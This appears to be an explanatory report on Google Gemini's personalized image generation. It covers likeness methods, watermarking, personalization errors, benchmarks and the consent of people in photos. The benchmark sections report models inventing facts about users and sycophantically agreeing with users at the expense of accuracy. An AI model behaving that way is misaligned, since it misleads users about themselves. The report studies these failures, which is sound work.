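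Google trains its models on some of the summaries and inferences that Gemini produces when it retrieves a user's data, after taking steps to reduce the personal information in them. An inference that a family likes camping could therefore end up in the training data even if the family's camping photos do not.

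## How the Nano Banana model draws a particular person

Nano Banana 2 can draw a baby born in 2026, although the model's knowledge stops in January 2025. That date comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026). A model card is a developer's short description of a model, its test results and its known faults.

The model wasn't trained on pictures of this baby, but it learned from its training how faces in general change with angle, light, age and expression. It lacks only the details of this one face, such as the shape of the chin or the distance between the eyes, which a photo can supply. A developer can either train the model further on photos of the person or, as Gemini does, include a photo with each request.

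### Fine-tuning compared with reference photos

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In 2022, Nataniel Ruiz and colleagues at Google Research and Boston University published DreamBooth, which fine-tunes an image model on three to five photos of one subject, such as a dog. DreamBooth pairs the photos with a rare string of letters, written here as [V], and adjusts the model's parameters until the prompt "a [V] dog" produces that dog. The user can then ask for "a [V] dog on the moon".

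Training on so few pictures has a side effect, which is that the model starts to draw every dog like this one. Ruiz and colleagues countered it by mixing in ordinary dog pictures made by the original model. The training then minimizes

total error = error on the subject's photos + λ × error on the ordinary pictures

The number λ sets the weight of the ordinary pictures. If λ is 0, nothing preserves the model's general concept of a dog, and if it is very large, the model barely learns the new dog.

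The process took about five minutes on one AI chip and produced an altered copy of the whole model, which took up roughly 4 gigabytes for Stable Diffusion, a popular open model of the time. Later methods store only the changes, in a much smaller file, but that file can still be used to generate the person's likeness until someone deletes it.

A reference photo doesn't change the model's parameters. Software converts the photo into tokens and places them in the context window with the text of the request. Gemini models are transformers, neural networks that use a mechanism called attention to weigh the tokens in the window against each other. When the model generates the part of Maya's picture that shows Tom's face, it can give most weight to the tokens from Tom's photo. People were already using the original Nano Banana this way, uploading large numbers of photos to turn themselves into digital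 miniature figures, according to heise's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2*.

| | Fine-tuning (DreamBooth) | Reference photos (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Photos needed | Three to five | One can be enough |
| Preparation | About five minutes on one chip | None |
| Adding another person | More training | Another photo in the request |
| What remains afterwards | An altered model or a file of changes | The original photo, the chat and the new picture |

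*Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* (Fortin and Alessio, 2026) describes a demonstration app that uses a single photo of a pet to show the animal at landmarks around the world.

Fine-tuning would be an awkward choice for a free feature. If 10 million people each wanted a model of their own face, training the models at five minutes each would take one chip 95 years. If each model were the size of Stable Diffusion, storing them all would take 40 million gigabytes. Google could afford the chips and could store the changes more compactly, but many of those people would make two or three pictures and never return. With reference photos, Google can use the same model for everyone, and it advertises images "in seconds".

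Fine-tuning still has some advantages. It can use several photos that show a face from different angles, whereas a model given one front-facing photo has to infer the profile. A film studio that needs thousands of pictures of one character might also prefer to train once instead of processing the same photos with every request.

The "face model" that Google Photos creates for Face Groups is separate from Nano Banana and exists whether or not anyone asks Gemini for a portrait.

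### Which model serves the feature

Google has released five models under the Nano Banana name.

| Name | Technical name | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | August 2025 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Image | November 2025 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | February 2026 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | June 2026 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | – | October 2026 |

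As of December 2026, Nano Banana 2.1 probably makes the personalized images. Google released it on 6 October, according to *Nano Banana 2.1 Now In Google AI Mode In Search* (Schwartz, 2026). The next day, *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1* (Loupia, 2026) reported that Google had deployed it in the Gemini app and that it could keep a character's features the same across several images.

The evidence is indirect, because Google named Nano Banana 2 when it launched personalized images in April, and a general upgrade may not reach every feature at once. Google upgrades its products at different times, and began moving Google Pics, a separate app for making and editing images, to the new model only on 16 November, according to *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026).

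Google said 2.1 "outperforms our previous models across the board", with a notable gain in subject consistency, which includes likeness. The statement Schwartz quotes has no figures. Gangwar adds that in Google Pics, the new model is supposed to make fewer changes that the user didn't ask for. That would help someone who wants to correct Tom's hair without changing the rest of his appearance. The specifications and test results below are for Nano Banana 2 and its predecessors.

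Google discloses little about how these models work internally. It built Nano Banana 2 on Gemini 3 Flash, despite the "3.1" in the technical name, and Pro on the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the basis of the Lite model. All three model cards describe "natively multimodal" models, meaning one model handles both text and pictures. The Nano Banana 2 card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the architecture and training data, and doesn't explain how the model turns its output into pixels.

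Google did not specify in its April announcement whether Gemini writes a full instruction for Nano Banana or gives it condensed facts about the user. Either design is feasible with Nano Banana 2 as the base model. It accepts documents as well as prompts and pictures, and it can reason about them, so it could work out a camping scene from the facts by itself.

### Limits on people, photos and pixels

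Google says Nano Banana 2 can preserve the likeness of up to five characters in one workflow. Raisinghani puts the limit for objects at 14, while Google puts it at ten for the Gemini app.

Maya's family of four is within the limit, and her mother would make five. The dog would probably count as a sixth character, since one of Raisinghani's sample prompts uses "characters" for three fluffy creatures building a tree house. Google doesn't forbid a sixth, and another sample prompt asks for 14 "characters and items" at a farm, all with consistent identities. But Google claims to maintain resemblance only for up to five characters, so larger families will probably see more mistakes.

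A developer can include at most 14 images in a prompt, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)*. That would be enough for three photos of each of the four people in Maya's family. Google has not said how many the Gemini app uses. The same page lists a context window of 131,072 tokens, while the model card lists up to 1 million. The difference hardly matters for family portraits, since 14 photos at an illustrative 1,000 tokens each would take up about 11% of the smaller window.

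Resolution probably matters more. Developers can choose 512 pixels, 1K, 2K or 4K, but free users of the app download at 1K. If each face in a group portrait is a tenth as wide as the picture, it is about 100 pixels wide at 1K, 200 at 2K and 400 at 4K. A hundred pixels is enough to recognize someone, but it leaves little room for the small details that distinguish Tom from his brother. Small text is often blurry at 1K, according to the model card, and small faces may well have the same problem.

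### How researchers measure likeness

Identity preservation is how well a generated picture keeps the features that make someone recognizable while the pose, clothing, setting or style changes. Researchers measure it with software or human votes.

The software method compares face embeddings. These work like the text embeddings used in search, except that a close match suggests the same person instead of a similar meaning. A researcher uses a face recognition network to make one embedding from the reference photo and another from the generated face, then calculates their cosine similarity.

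Two real photos of the same person score below a perfect 1, so the score real photos get is a better target for generated pictures. Ruiz and colleagues measured this kind of ceiling when they tested DreamBooth on 30 pets and objects with 25 prompts each, using embeddings of whole images instead of faces. On their preferred measure, real photos of the same subject scored 0.774 against each other, DreamBooth's pictures scored 0.696, and a rival method's pictures scored 0.569. DreamBooth's score is quite good given that real photos reached only 0.774.

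Similarity scores from face embeddings can also be misleading. If Maya asks for a picture of Tom laughing in profile and the model pastes in his passport photo, the score will be nearly perfect even though the picture is useless. The model card lists infrequent copying and pasting from the user's image as a known fault. The opposite error is likely with claymation, because a clay figure with an exaggerated nose may be obviously Tom to his children but score badly on a network trained on photographs.

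Human votes handle clay figures better. Raters see two models' pictures for the same request, side by side, and choose the better one. Google converts the choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. On the standard scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points means about 64%.

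The raters who vote presumably don't know the people in the test photos, so they can compare a portrait with a reference picture but may not notice a smile that the person never makes. Elo scores are also relative, so a model could win most of its comparisons and still produce portraits that the person's family would reject, if the other models were worse. Neither measure shows what share of portraits friends and family would accept as a good likeness, which would be the most useful number for a user.

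### Test results for one person and for several

Google DeepMind published votes on character editing (changing a picture of a character according to an instruction) and on requests that combine several inputs. The results for Pro come from the *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), and the February results from the card for Nano Banana 2. Scores from the two cards are not on a common scale, so the table compares models only within the same test. For Nano Banana 2, it uses the February scores from runs without extra reasoning or web search.

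| Test | Models compared | Elo scores | Implied win rate of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character editing, November 2025 | Pro and the original | 1176 and 1075 | 64% |
| Multi-character editing, November 2025 | Pro and the original | 1213 and 950 | 82% |
| Character editing, February 2026 | Nano Banana 2 and the original | 1049 and 952 | 64% |
| Character editing, February 2026 | Nano Banana 2 and Pro | 1049 and 1050 | 50% |
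| One to three inputs, February 2026 | Nano Banana 2 and Pro | 1016 and 1056 | 44% |

The win rates are conversions that use the formula above. They assume that Google used the standard scale, which the cards don't specify.

Drawing several people in one picture is a separate problem. The original Nano Banana beat OpenAI's GPT-Image 1 at character editing, 1075 to 1016, but lost 950 to 997 when there was more than one character. Pro improved on the original most in this multi-character test, so anyone who had given up on a family portrait in the autumn of 2025 would have had good reason to try again.

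It is less clear whether Nano Banana 2 kept that gain. Google DeepMind says it tested multi-character requests for the February card, but the results don't include a separate score for them. The closest test uses up to three inputs, which may include objects and backgrounds as well as people. Nano Banana 2 trails Pro by 40 points on that test, or by 19 with reasoning and web search turned on. For one person, the two models are level. So the model that free users got in June was probably as good as Pro at drawing Maya alone and slightly worse at drawing her family.

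Group portraits would be harder even if the model drew each face equally well. If it gets any one face right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all four faces are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

About one family portrait in five would then have at least one wrong face. The 95% figure is hypothetical, and Google's scores can't be converted into a real rate.

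Google also ran these tests itself and chose the prompts and competitors. The general ranking has some outside support. In August 2025, the original Nano Banana ranked first for image editing on LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between anonymous models. But those visitors judged edits of every kind, and a model can do well there by changing backgrounds neatly.

According to both cards, character consistency between the user's photo and the result "is not always perfect," and the model occasionally confuses left and right. A request to put Tom on the left and his brother on the right may therefore produce an image with their positions reversed. If the brothers look alike, Maya might think the model got their faces wrong.

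### How Google marks the pictures as AI-made

A good likeness can pass for a photograph, at least when the user asks for a realistic style. Google uses three kinds of mark to show that AI made the picture.

The visible watermark is a small Gemini sparkle in the corner of the image. When Google launched Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, it kept the sparkle for free users and Pro subscribers but removed it for Ultra subscribers. Anyone can see the mark without special software, but can also crop it out.

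SynthID is an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. One neural network makes tiny changes to pixels across the picture, and a second detects the pattern. Because the pattern is spread out, a cropped picture can still contain enough of it to detect. Google designed SynthID to withstand common edits such as filters, color changes and the compression that apps apply to shared photos.

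The third mark is a record stored in the image file that can show which tool made the picture and how someone edited it. It follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, a group of technology and media companies. A cryptographic signature lets checking software detect whether anyone has altered the record. Someone can still remove the record altogether, and a screenshot doesn't include it because the screenshot is a new file.

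| Mark | Usually survives | Often lost through |
|---|---|---|
| Visible sparkle | Screenshots and compression | Cropping or retouching |
| SynthID | Screenshots, moderate cropping, filters and compression | Deliberate removal or heavy alteration |
| C2PA record | Copying the original file | Screenshots and apps that strip metadata |

If Maya sends her mother a screenshot of the claymation picture, it won't include the C2PA record, but it should still have the sparkle and SynthID. If her mother crops the picture to show only the children, SynthID may be the only mark left.

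Independent tests suggest that SynthID survives accidental damage much better than deliberate attempts to remove it. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo reported that their removal tool, UnMarker, defeated it in most of their test images, although Google disputed the success rate. Other researchers have weakened several kinds of invisible watermark by having another image model redraw the picture with slight changes. Removing a watermark in these ways takes some effort and can damage the image, so most people who share a family portrait will never try it, but someone who wants to pass off a fake as real might.

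Users can upload a picture to the Gemini app and ask whether it contains a SynthID watermark. Raisinghani wrote that users did this more than 20 million times between November 2025 and late February 2026, and that Google would soon add a check for C2PA records. A positive result is good evidence that a Google model made or edited the picture, but a negative result is weak evidence that the picture is real, because another company's model may have made it without SynthID or someone may have removed the watermark.

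## When Gemini guesses wrong about the user

A picture can be an excellent likeness of Maya and still be wrong about her, because Gemini has to work out what she likes before Nano Banana draws anything. Three different failures can spoil the result:

- A false belief is an inference about the user that isn't true. Maya's picture includes a golf bag because Gemini has concluded that she loves golf, and she doesn't.
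- Over-personalization is the use of a true fact where it doesn't belong. Maya does love camping, but she asked for a birthday card for a colleague and got a tent on it.
- A drawing error is a true and relevant fact, drawn badly. Maya plays the cello, and the cello in her picture has six strings.

To check for a false belief, Maya can write the inference as a sentence, such as "I love golf," and decide whether it is true. To check for over-personalization, she can ask whether she would have mentioned the fact to a human illustrator doing the same job. She would mention camping for a family portrait but not for the card. To check for a drawing error, she can turn Personal Intelligence off, type the facts herself and attach the photo. If the cello still has six strings, the error comes from image generation rather than personalization.

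Some details fit none of these descriptions, because an image model also invents things to fill a scene. Repeating the request, as with the five dream houses, helps distinguish invented details from inferences about the user.

The right correction depends on which failure occurred. If Maya gets rid of the tent by telling Gemini "I don't like camping", her next card may be fine, but that false statement could spoil her next family portrait.

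### Google's list of known errors

In January, Venkatachary listed eight known problems with Personal Intelligence and illustrated them all with text answers. The last column of the table gives hypothetical examples of the same problems in pictures.

| Known error | Google's example | Possible result in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| "Tunnel vision" about one interest | A trip to Australia planned around coffee shops | A dream house with an espresso bar in every room |
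| Confusing the user with someone else | Concert tips based on heavy metal tickets bought for a brother | The user in a band T-shirt, surrounded by guitars |
| Incomplete information | A summary of last month that covers a fraction of it | Favorite things that are only the ones with receipts |
| Mixed-up dates | A future application deadline treated as past | A graduation portrait for a course the user hasn't started |
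| Misread relationships | A mother taken for a grandmother, or a sibling for a friend | A family portrait without the user's sister |
| Missed life changes | An anniversary dinner with a former partner | The former partner in the family portrait |
| Purchases taken as final | A sequel suggested to someone who returned the first book | A souvenir from a trip the user canceled |
| Overlooked corrections | A steakhouse suggested a week after "I don't usually eat steak" | Steak among the user's favorite things |

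Most of these eight errors are wrong assumptions about the user. Tunnel vision is the clear case of over-personalization, and Venkatachary gives two more examples of it. One user has an email about a job and gets answers that keep returning to software engineering. Another asks which socks to buy and gets suggestions only for running socks, because of an upcoming marathon. The paper is about text, so none of the eight is a drawing error.

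Divorces and deaths are harder to handle in a picture than in text. In a written answer, Gemini can avoid saying who belongs to the family, or ask the user, but a family portrait needs a definite set of faces. After a divorce, the former husband's face label remains in Google Photos until someone changes it, and fifteen years of photos with him will far outnumber six months of photos without him. A user whose father has died might be upset to see him in the portrait. Another bereaved user might ask for that picture, so a rule against drawing the dead wouldn't solve the problem.

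According to Venkatachary, Gemini overlooks corrections more often when the prompt is ambiguous. This is a problem for image generation, because prompts like "design my dream house" and "me and my favorite things" are very ambiguous.

Venkatachary separately warned of "unique risks of inaccuracy" in visual outputs but didn't specify them. Trusted testers were to try such outputs first, but the April launch announcement included no results from them, so outsiders can't tell whether Google reduced the risks or decided they were acceptable.

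### The parent at the golf course

Woodward gives an example of a mistake that a person could easily make too. Gemini finds hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and infers that the user loves golf. The user doesn't love golf but goes there for their son.

If this parent asks for "an illustration of me and my favorite things", Gemini will probably draw a cheerful figure with a golf club and a putting green in the background, even though the parent only puts up with golf for their son's sake. The son may be missing from the picture, since the prompt asks for things.

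Hundreds of photos look like strong evidence, but they may not distinguish a golfer from a golfer's parent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability,

odds of golfer to parent after the photos = odds before × P(photos if golfer) / P(photos if parent)

If both kinds of people are equally likely to have hundreds of photos at a golf course, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. Two hundred more photos of the same kind wouldn't help. Gemini would need different evidence, such as who is holding the club or whose name is on the bookings.

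The photos do support the more modest inference that this person spends a lot of time at a golf course, so a picture of "my typical Saturday" should probably show one. The mistake is inferring what people love from where they spend their time, and a prompt with the word "favorite" requires that inference.

Woodward suggests correcting Gemini by telling it "I don't like golf". The parent would probably notice the mistake in a text answer, which would mention golf explicitly, but could take a golf bag in the corner of a picture for decoration. The correction also leaves out the more important fact, the son.

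### What journalists found

There are few published tests of the image feature. The most informative is TechRadar's *Gemini can now see your Google Photos*, whose reviewer tried three prompts when the feature was new and still required a subscription.

The reviewer first asked for a cinematic scene from his life. Gemini produced "a very good AI likeness" of him gazing at the rain from an old hotel, with a notebook, a compass and a small plane outside. He compared it to his many photos from trips and hotel lounges. He then asked for a character in a fantasy adventure. The image had armor, a glowing staff and a castle, but the face, expression and posture were recognizably his.

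For the third, he asked to see himself doing his favorite hobbies in an exaggerated way. He got floating books, another small plane, distant planets and a pair of wings. Most of it seemed to follow from his photos and other data, but not the wings, which Gemini couldn't explain.

The wings could reflect a mistaken inference that the user is interested in birds, exaggerate a real interest in travel, or be a detail Nano Banana added without any basis. Three pictures from three different prompts aren't enough to tell which, though running the hobby prompt five more times would have helped.

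The successes are also hard to judge. TechRadar's reviewer can judge the likeness, but it's harder to tell whether Gemini picked up on his hobbies, because books, a compass and a plane would suit many professional gadget reviewers. People tend to accept vague descriptions as portraits of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. A fairer test would mix his picture with others made from strangers' accounts, all showing his face, and ask him to pick out the one based on his own hobbies.

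Tom's Guide has covered the feature more than once without testing it much. *I just tried Gemini's new 'Personal Intelligence'* shows several pictures but relies on Google's sample prompts and reports no errors. *Google just unlocked Gemini's smartest AI image feature for free* also relies on Google's examples.

Tom's Guide was much more critical of Personal Intelligence in text. In *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, Amanda Caswell describes asking for a chicken recipe and getting one introduced with a reminder about a book fair in September. The book fair was real, so the problem was over-personalization, not wrong information. She reports that this happened nearly every time, and that she noticed how bad it was only by comparison with a work account that didn't have the feature. The equivalent in image generation would be asking for a picture of a roast chicken for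 a menu and getting one with a stack of the user's novels beside the plate.

These trials show that the failures happen, but can't show how often. TechRadar's reviewer got a good likeness three times out of three. If the true failure rate were 63%, three successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05

At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 63%. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59. Those would also have to come from many different accounts, because a reviewer with a well-labeled photo library could get good results every time while someone with a shared family account gets bad ones.

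### Experiments on invented and outdated facts

Researchers have run much larger tests on personalized text. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) at Meta, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT built a benchmark from more than a million real, anonymized social media interactions. They pooled the histories of people with similar interests to create 200 artificial users, then had GPT-5.5 write matching posts, chats and calendars. The average history was about 400,000 tokens long.

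The best system scored 53.7% overall, but that figure includes tasks that have little to do with pictures, such as ranking a social media feed. Four tasks are more relevant here. The researchers ran each of them two ways, with the full history in the model's context window and with a short profile the model had written from that history.

| Task (score in %) | GPT-5.5, full history | GPT-5.5, profile | Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | Gemini 3.5 Flash, profile |
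|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not inventing a fact the user never shared | 89.0 | 83.3 | 47.0 | 72.2 |
| Noticing that a preference has changed | 73.1 | 79.7 | 63.7 | 67.4 |
| Leaving personal facts out of a general answer | 85.2 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| Keeping quiet about a sensitive event | 64.2 | 63.1 | 38.0 | 60.2 |

The tests in the first row check for a kind of false belief. Each gives the model a small task that depends on a personal fact missing from the history. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed more than half of these tests when it had the full history. Gemini faces the same problem when a user asks it to draw "our favorite activity" and the account contains no good evidence of what that is.

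The second row covers outdated interests. Depending on the system, about 26% to 51% of answers relied on a preference that no longer applied, such as planning a cruise or practicing Spanish. Mem0, a memory tool that stores short dated facts and retrieves the ones closest in meaning to the request, did worst. Jiang and colleagues explain that a fact can be on the right topic and still be out of date. Dense retrieval has the same weakness unless something else checks dates, because an old interest is just as similar to the query as a current one.

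The benchmark covers only 30 days per user. Many Gmail accounts go back more than a decade, which gives Gemini more repeated evidence of lasting interests but also many more abandoned hobbies.

### Experiments on over-personalization

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, looked at true facts in the wrong place. They wrote 1,700 test questions for 20 users, based on long conversations from an existing dataset, and gave six language models the questions with and without a memory of those conversations. They tested three problems:

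- irrelevance, when a personal fact appears in an answer that doesn't need it;
- repetition, when different questions get nearly the same personalized answer;
- sycophancy, when the model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy.

Adding memory lowered the overall score in every case, by 26.2% to 61.1% of the score without it. Without memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6 out of 100 on questions unrelated to the user's interests. It scored 69.0 with simple retrieval and 25.7 with the most elaborate memory system.

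Part of this drop comes from the comparison itself. A model that knows nothing about a user can hardly mention the user's hobbies, so the score without memory is bound to be near 100. The gap between the two memory systems is more informative. Hu and colleagues found that systems that summarize the user's personality tended to do worse than systems that only fetch old messages. That may matter for Gemini's stored "personal insights", though the benchmark didn't include Google's system.

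One set of questions was designed to mislead the model by resembling the user's interests without being about the user. On these questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score dropped from 95.2 to 40.2 with simple retrieval. Image requests can lead to the same mistake. For example, a coffee lover who asks for a café scene for a client's flyer wants a café that suits the client.

Hu and colleagues also found a likely cause. Relative to length, the models gave more than twice as much attention to the retrieved memories as to the question. The memory systems also returned memories even when none were relevant. Filters added afterwards helped only partly and often reduced useful personalization.

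The measure of repetition would work for pictures too:

repetition score = 1 − average cosine similarity between all pairs of answers

A researcher could use one account to ask for pictures of a dream house, a perfect vacation and a birthday party, then compare the pictures' embeddings. High similarity would suggest that the same hobby dominates all three, but the researcher would have to allow for the user's face, which would also make the pictures look alike.

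Over-personalization is more serious when the fact is private. Google says Gemini aims not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health. In Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, artificial users who had been through events such as surgery, a divorce or a miscarriage asked about something else. Gemini 3.5 Flash leaked private information in 36.6% of cases when given the full history, and in 6.5% when given the short profile.

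GPT-5.5 hardly changed on this task, and it did somewhat worse with a profile across three restraint tasks. So a summary was safer for the Gemini model, but it isn't always. The Gemini result is mildly encouraging for Google, whose context packing also condenses personal data. The app has other safeguards too, so 36.6% shouldn't be read as its error rate.

### What carries over to pictures

All of these benchmarks test text. PersonaMem-v3 includes images and videos, but only as written descriptions. The benchmarks are still relevant to personalized pictures, because a model that uses outdated information, such as a cruise the user is no longer planning, can make the same mistake in a picture as in a paragraph.

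OP-Bench's numbers don't apply to Gemini's image generation, because much of the benchmark tests whether a model can answer an impersonal question without bringing up the user, while "me and my favorite things" asks for personal facts. Google's image prompts should therefore lead to fewer irrelevant personal details and more wrong guesses about the user, since the model has to decide what the user loves. A chatbot can write "you seem to enjoy golf" or ask a question first, but a drawing of a golf bag doesn't show that the model is guessing.

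People also use pictures differently from text. Caswell could see the book fair in the first line of the recipe and ignore it, but a user may post a picture of "a scene from my life" before noticing the hospital bracelet on the figure's wrist. None of these benchmarks measures drawing errors, which need separate tests, such as those for facial likeness.

Researchers could test this directly with a simple study in which a few hundred volunteers write down their favorite things and then each run the same prompts several times. The volunteers would mark every object in the pictures as true or false, wanted or unwanted, and drawn well or badly. This would give a rate for each of the three failures, which neither the journalists' trials nor the text benchmarks can provide.

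### Does more personal data give better pictures?

Ars Technica wrote in its April report on the image feature that adding more personal data to a prompt generally improves the result. The first piece of data obviously helps, since Gemini can't draw Maya without any personal data but can make a portrait of her from one labeled photo. It is less clear that another email helps when Gemini already has thousands.

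*Long Context, Less Focus* (Gu, 2026) tests how well models personalize responses as the material about a user grows. The model must pick the best of five responses to a vague request, using preferences buried in up to 256,000 tokens of synthetic text. Each wrong option has one flaw, such as a missing requirement or an invented detail, and random guessing would score 20%. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 79% of the time with 1,000 tokens of background and 58% with 128,000. All six models that could handle the longest texts did worse on them than at 1,000 tokens, although some improved between intermediate lengths.

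Gu's explanation is that attention is a fixed budget. Suppose m relevant tokens each get w times the weight of an irrelevant one, in a context of n tokens. The relevant tokens' share of attention is then

m × w / (m × w + n − m)

With 100 relevant tokens and a weight w of 50, the share is about 85% in a context of 1,000 tokens and about 4% in one of 128,000. Accuracy also fell in the results, but by less than the formula suggests, with Gemini 3 Flash losing only about a quarter of its accuracy. Real models have many layers and can learn to focus more sharply, whereas the formula keeps w fixed.

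The privacy half of the benchmark is weaker evidence. Models had to count and identify items such as phone numbers in the text, and they did worse as the text grew. GPT-5.2's score fell from 63% to 54%. Losing track of private details makes them harder to leave out, but Gu didn't measure whether the models revealed them.

Askour and Merimi (2026), in *When More Data Is Not Enough*, tested relevance separately from length. They set up a shopping assistant for a home-furnishing retailer and had two invented customers ask for help making a bedroom feel more spacious. Over 320 runs, the assistant received every possible combination of five facts about the market or the store, five times for each customer. Two of the facts were relevant, such as a competitor's promotion on bedroom furniture, and three were irrelevant, such as a surplus of wallpaper.

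On a scale from 0 to 1, each relevant fact raised the quality of the recommendations by 0.023 on average, and each irrelevant one lowered it by 0.034. For one customer, quality was 0.81 with no extra facts, 0.92 with the best small set and 0.76 with all five. The averages are more reliable than one customer's scores because repeated runs with identical inputs varied a lot. The model recommended wallpaper even though the researchers had told it to disregard irrelevant facts.

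The experiment doesn't refute Ars Technica's claim. The five facts were about the store and its market, and Askour and Merimi write that their findings don't challenge the value of knowing more about the customer. But the experiment does show that a model can't always be relied on to ignore irrelevant details, whether they concern surplus wallpaper or a brother's concert tickets.

Jiang and colleagues come closest to testing the claim on personal data. They gave models a short profile of the user and then added 40 raw posts. Ordinary posts changed restraint scores by less than one point, but with posts about sensitive events, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 5.5 points lower and GPT-5.5 scored 2.5 points lower. A moderate amount of extra everyday data may therefore do little harm, while even a small amount of data about sensitive events can make models less restrained.

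The claim in Ars Technica is therefore right about facts that the request needs, but wrong as a general rule about how much data Gemini has. Maya could connect only Google Photos, which would keep receipts for other people's presents from influencing her pictures. But Gemini would then have to infer her favorite things mainly from her photos, and photos misled it about the parent at the golf course.

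## Consent of the user and of other people in the photos

Gemini can draw Maya's husband, Tom, because Maya connected her Google Photos library. Google asked for her permission but not his. Whether her permission is enough depends on what she agreed to and whether she could agree for anyone else.

### What the user agrees to

Google accurately calls connecting apps "an opt-in experience", meaning it stays off until the user turns it on. According to Google's March help page, eligible users see a card in the Gemini app, tap "Get started" and choose "Connect all", "Choose apps" or "Don't connect".

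Personal Intelligence is off until Maya connects an app. After that, it is on in every new chat unless she turns it off. Even if she turns it off for one chat, Google still saves that chat to her account, and Gemini can use it to personalize a later one. To avoid that, she has to start a temporary chat.

During setup, users can choose which apps to connect to Gemini, but not what Gemini may do with each app's data. For example, they can connect Gmail and leave out Google Photos, but the setup steps don't let them allow Gemini to find old photos while forbidding it to make new pictures from them.

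### Does an early choice cover later uses?

When Personal Intelligence launched in January, some people had already connected Gmail or Google Photos to Gemini for simple searches. Woodward wrote that those connections would keep working with limited features until the user chose the enhanced version. The help page instead says the old connections were reset, so users had to reconnect the apps. By either account, Google asked users to choose again before using their data for a new purpose.

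In April, Google did not ask for new consent from subscribers who had already linked their apps. Yet in February the help page still ruled out image generation, so a subscriber who read it carefully before connecting Google Photos would have concluded that Gemini would not use the photos to make new pictures. Venkatachary's January paper mentioned tests of visual outputs, but few people read a technical paper before connecting an app.

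Consent normally has to be informed, meaning that the person knows what they are agreeing to. By that standard, connecting Google Photos in February was not consent to personalized images in April.

Google's best defense is that users consent again with each prompt. This works well for prompts that mention people, since someone who types "create a claymation image of me and my family" is asking Gemini to use the family's faces. It is weaker for "design my dream house", because Gemini decides whether to look through Gmail for ideas, and the user may only want a picture of a house. Still, the user sees the picture first, so the harm from an unwanted detail is usually small.

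The defense fails for uses that no prompt requests, such as showing furniture ads to a user who asked only for a picture of a dream house. In October, *Google makes a privacy policy exception* (Sood, 2026) reported that Google had clarified in its privacy policy that it could use information shared through Personal Intelligence to personalize ads.

A one-time notice before the first personalized image would have fixed most of the problem in April. Google could have used it to tell users that Gemini was about to make new pictures from their photo library, and included a button to refuse. Responding would have taken one tap, and Google had asked for a similar choice three months earlier.

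### The argument about other people

Even perfect consent from Maya would leave a question about everyone else in her library. The argument that her consent is not enough runs as follows:

1. Maya consents to Gemini's use of her photo library.
2. The library contains other people's faces, such as Tom's, a neighbor's and those of children at a birthday party.
3. Nobody asked those people.
4. One person can't consent for another without the authority to do so.
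5. Therefore, Maya's consent doesn't cover the other people.

The argument is sound for most photo libraries. Maya may have asked Tom, but Google doesn't require her to, and she is unlikely to have asked the neighbor. As a parent, she can usually decide for her own children, but not for the other children at the party.

But the conclusion implies that someone has done something wrong only if using a face in this way requires the person's consent, and many uses of photos don't. Maya could paint Tom from a photo or print his face on a birthday cake without asking him, and most people wouldn't mind.

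Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, a use of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Relatives who pose for a holiday photo expect it to circulate within the family, and a clay-style version of the photo for the same family fits that expectation. A neighbor who happened to be in the background, however, didn't expect Google to measure his face or Gemini to put him in a new scene.

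The main objection is that none of this is new. Ars Technica pointed out in April that users could already give Nano Banana 2 pictures "of yourself or others". If Maya didn't need Tom's permission to upload his photo, it is hard to see why she needs it when Gemini picks the same photo for her.

This is a good objection to the claim that personalized images created the problem, but uploading the neighbor's photo without asking may have been wrong too. Automatic selection also makes such pictures much easier to produce, since a portrait of six relatives no longer takes up to six uploads. On its product page, Google invites users to "effortlessly bring you and your loved ones into new scenes". People will presumably make more pictures of each other as a result.

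There are also differences in kind. If Gemini mistakes Tom's brother for Tom, the brother appears in a picture even though neither he nor Maya chose to include him. Automatic selection also depends on Face Groups, which processes the whole library before anyone asks for a picture. The setting is years older than Gemini, but people who want to connect Google Photos have a new reason to turn it on.

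The objection is weakest for inferences. According to Google's privacy page for Google Photos, the service may guess the ages and locations of the people in a user's top face groups, and Gemini adds its own insights about the user's relationships. An uploaded snapshot of Tom reveals much less. The settings for this are in Maya's account, so Tom can't check or correct what Gemini has inferred about him without her help.

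### Whose consent counts in Illinois and Texas

Illinois and Texas require companies to get consent from the person whose face they measure, whoever owns the photo. The Illinois law is the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), usually called BIPA. The Texas law is part of the state's *Business and Commerce Code* and is often called CUBI (Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier).

| | Illinois | Texas |
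|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | A scan of face geometry | A record of face geometry captured for a commercial purpose |
| Whose consent counts | The person scanned, or a legally authorized representative | The person scanned |
| Form of consent | Written notice, then a written release | Notice, then consent |
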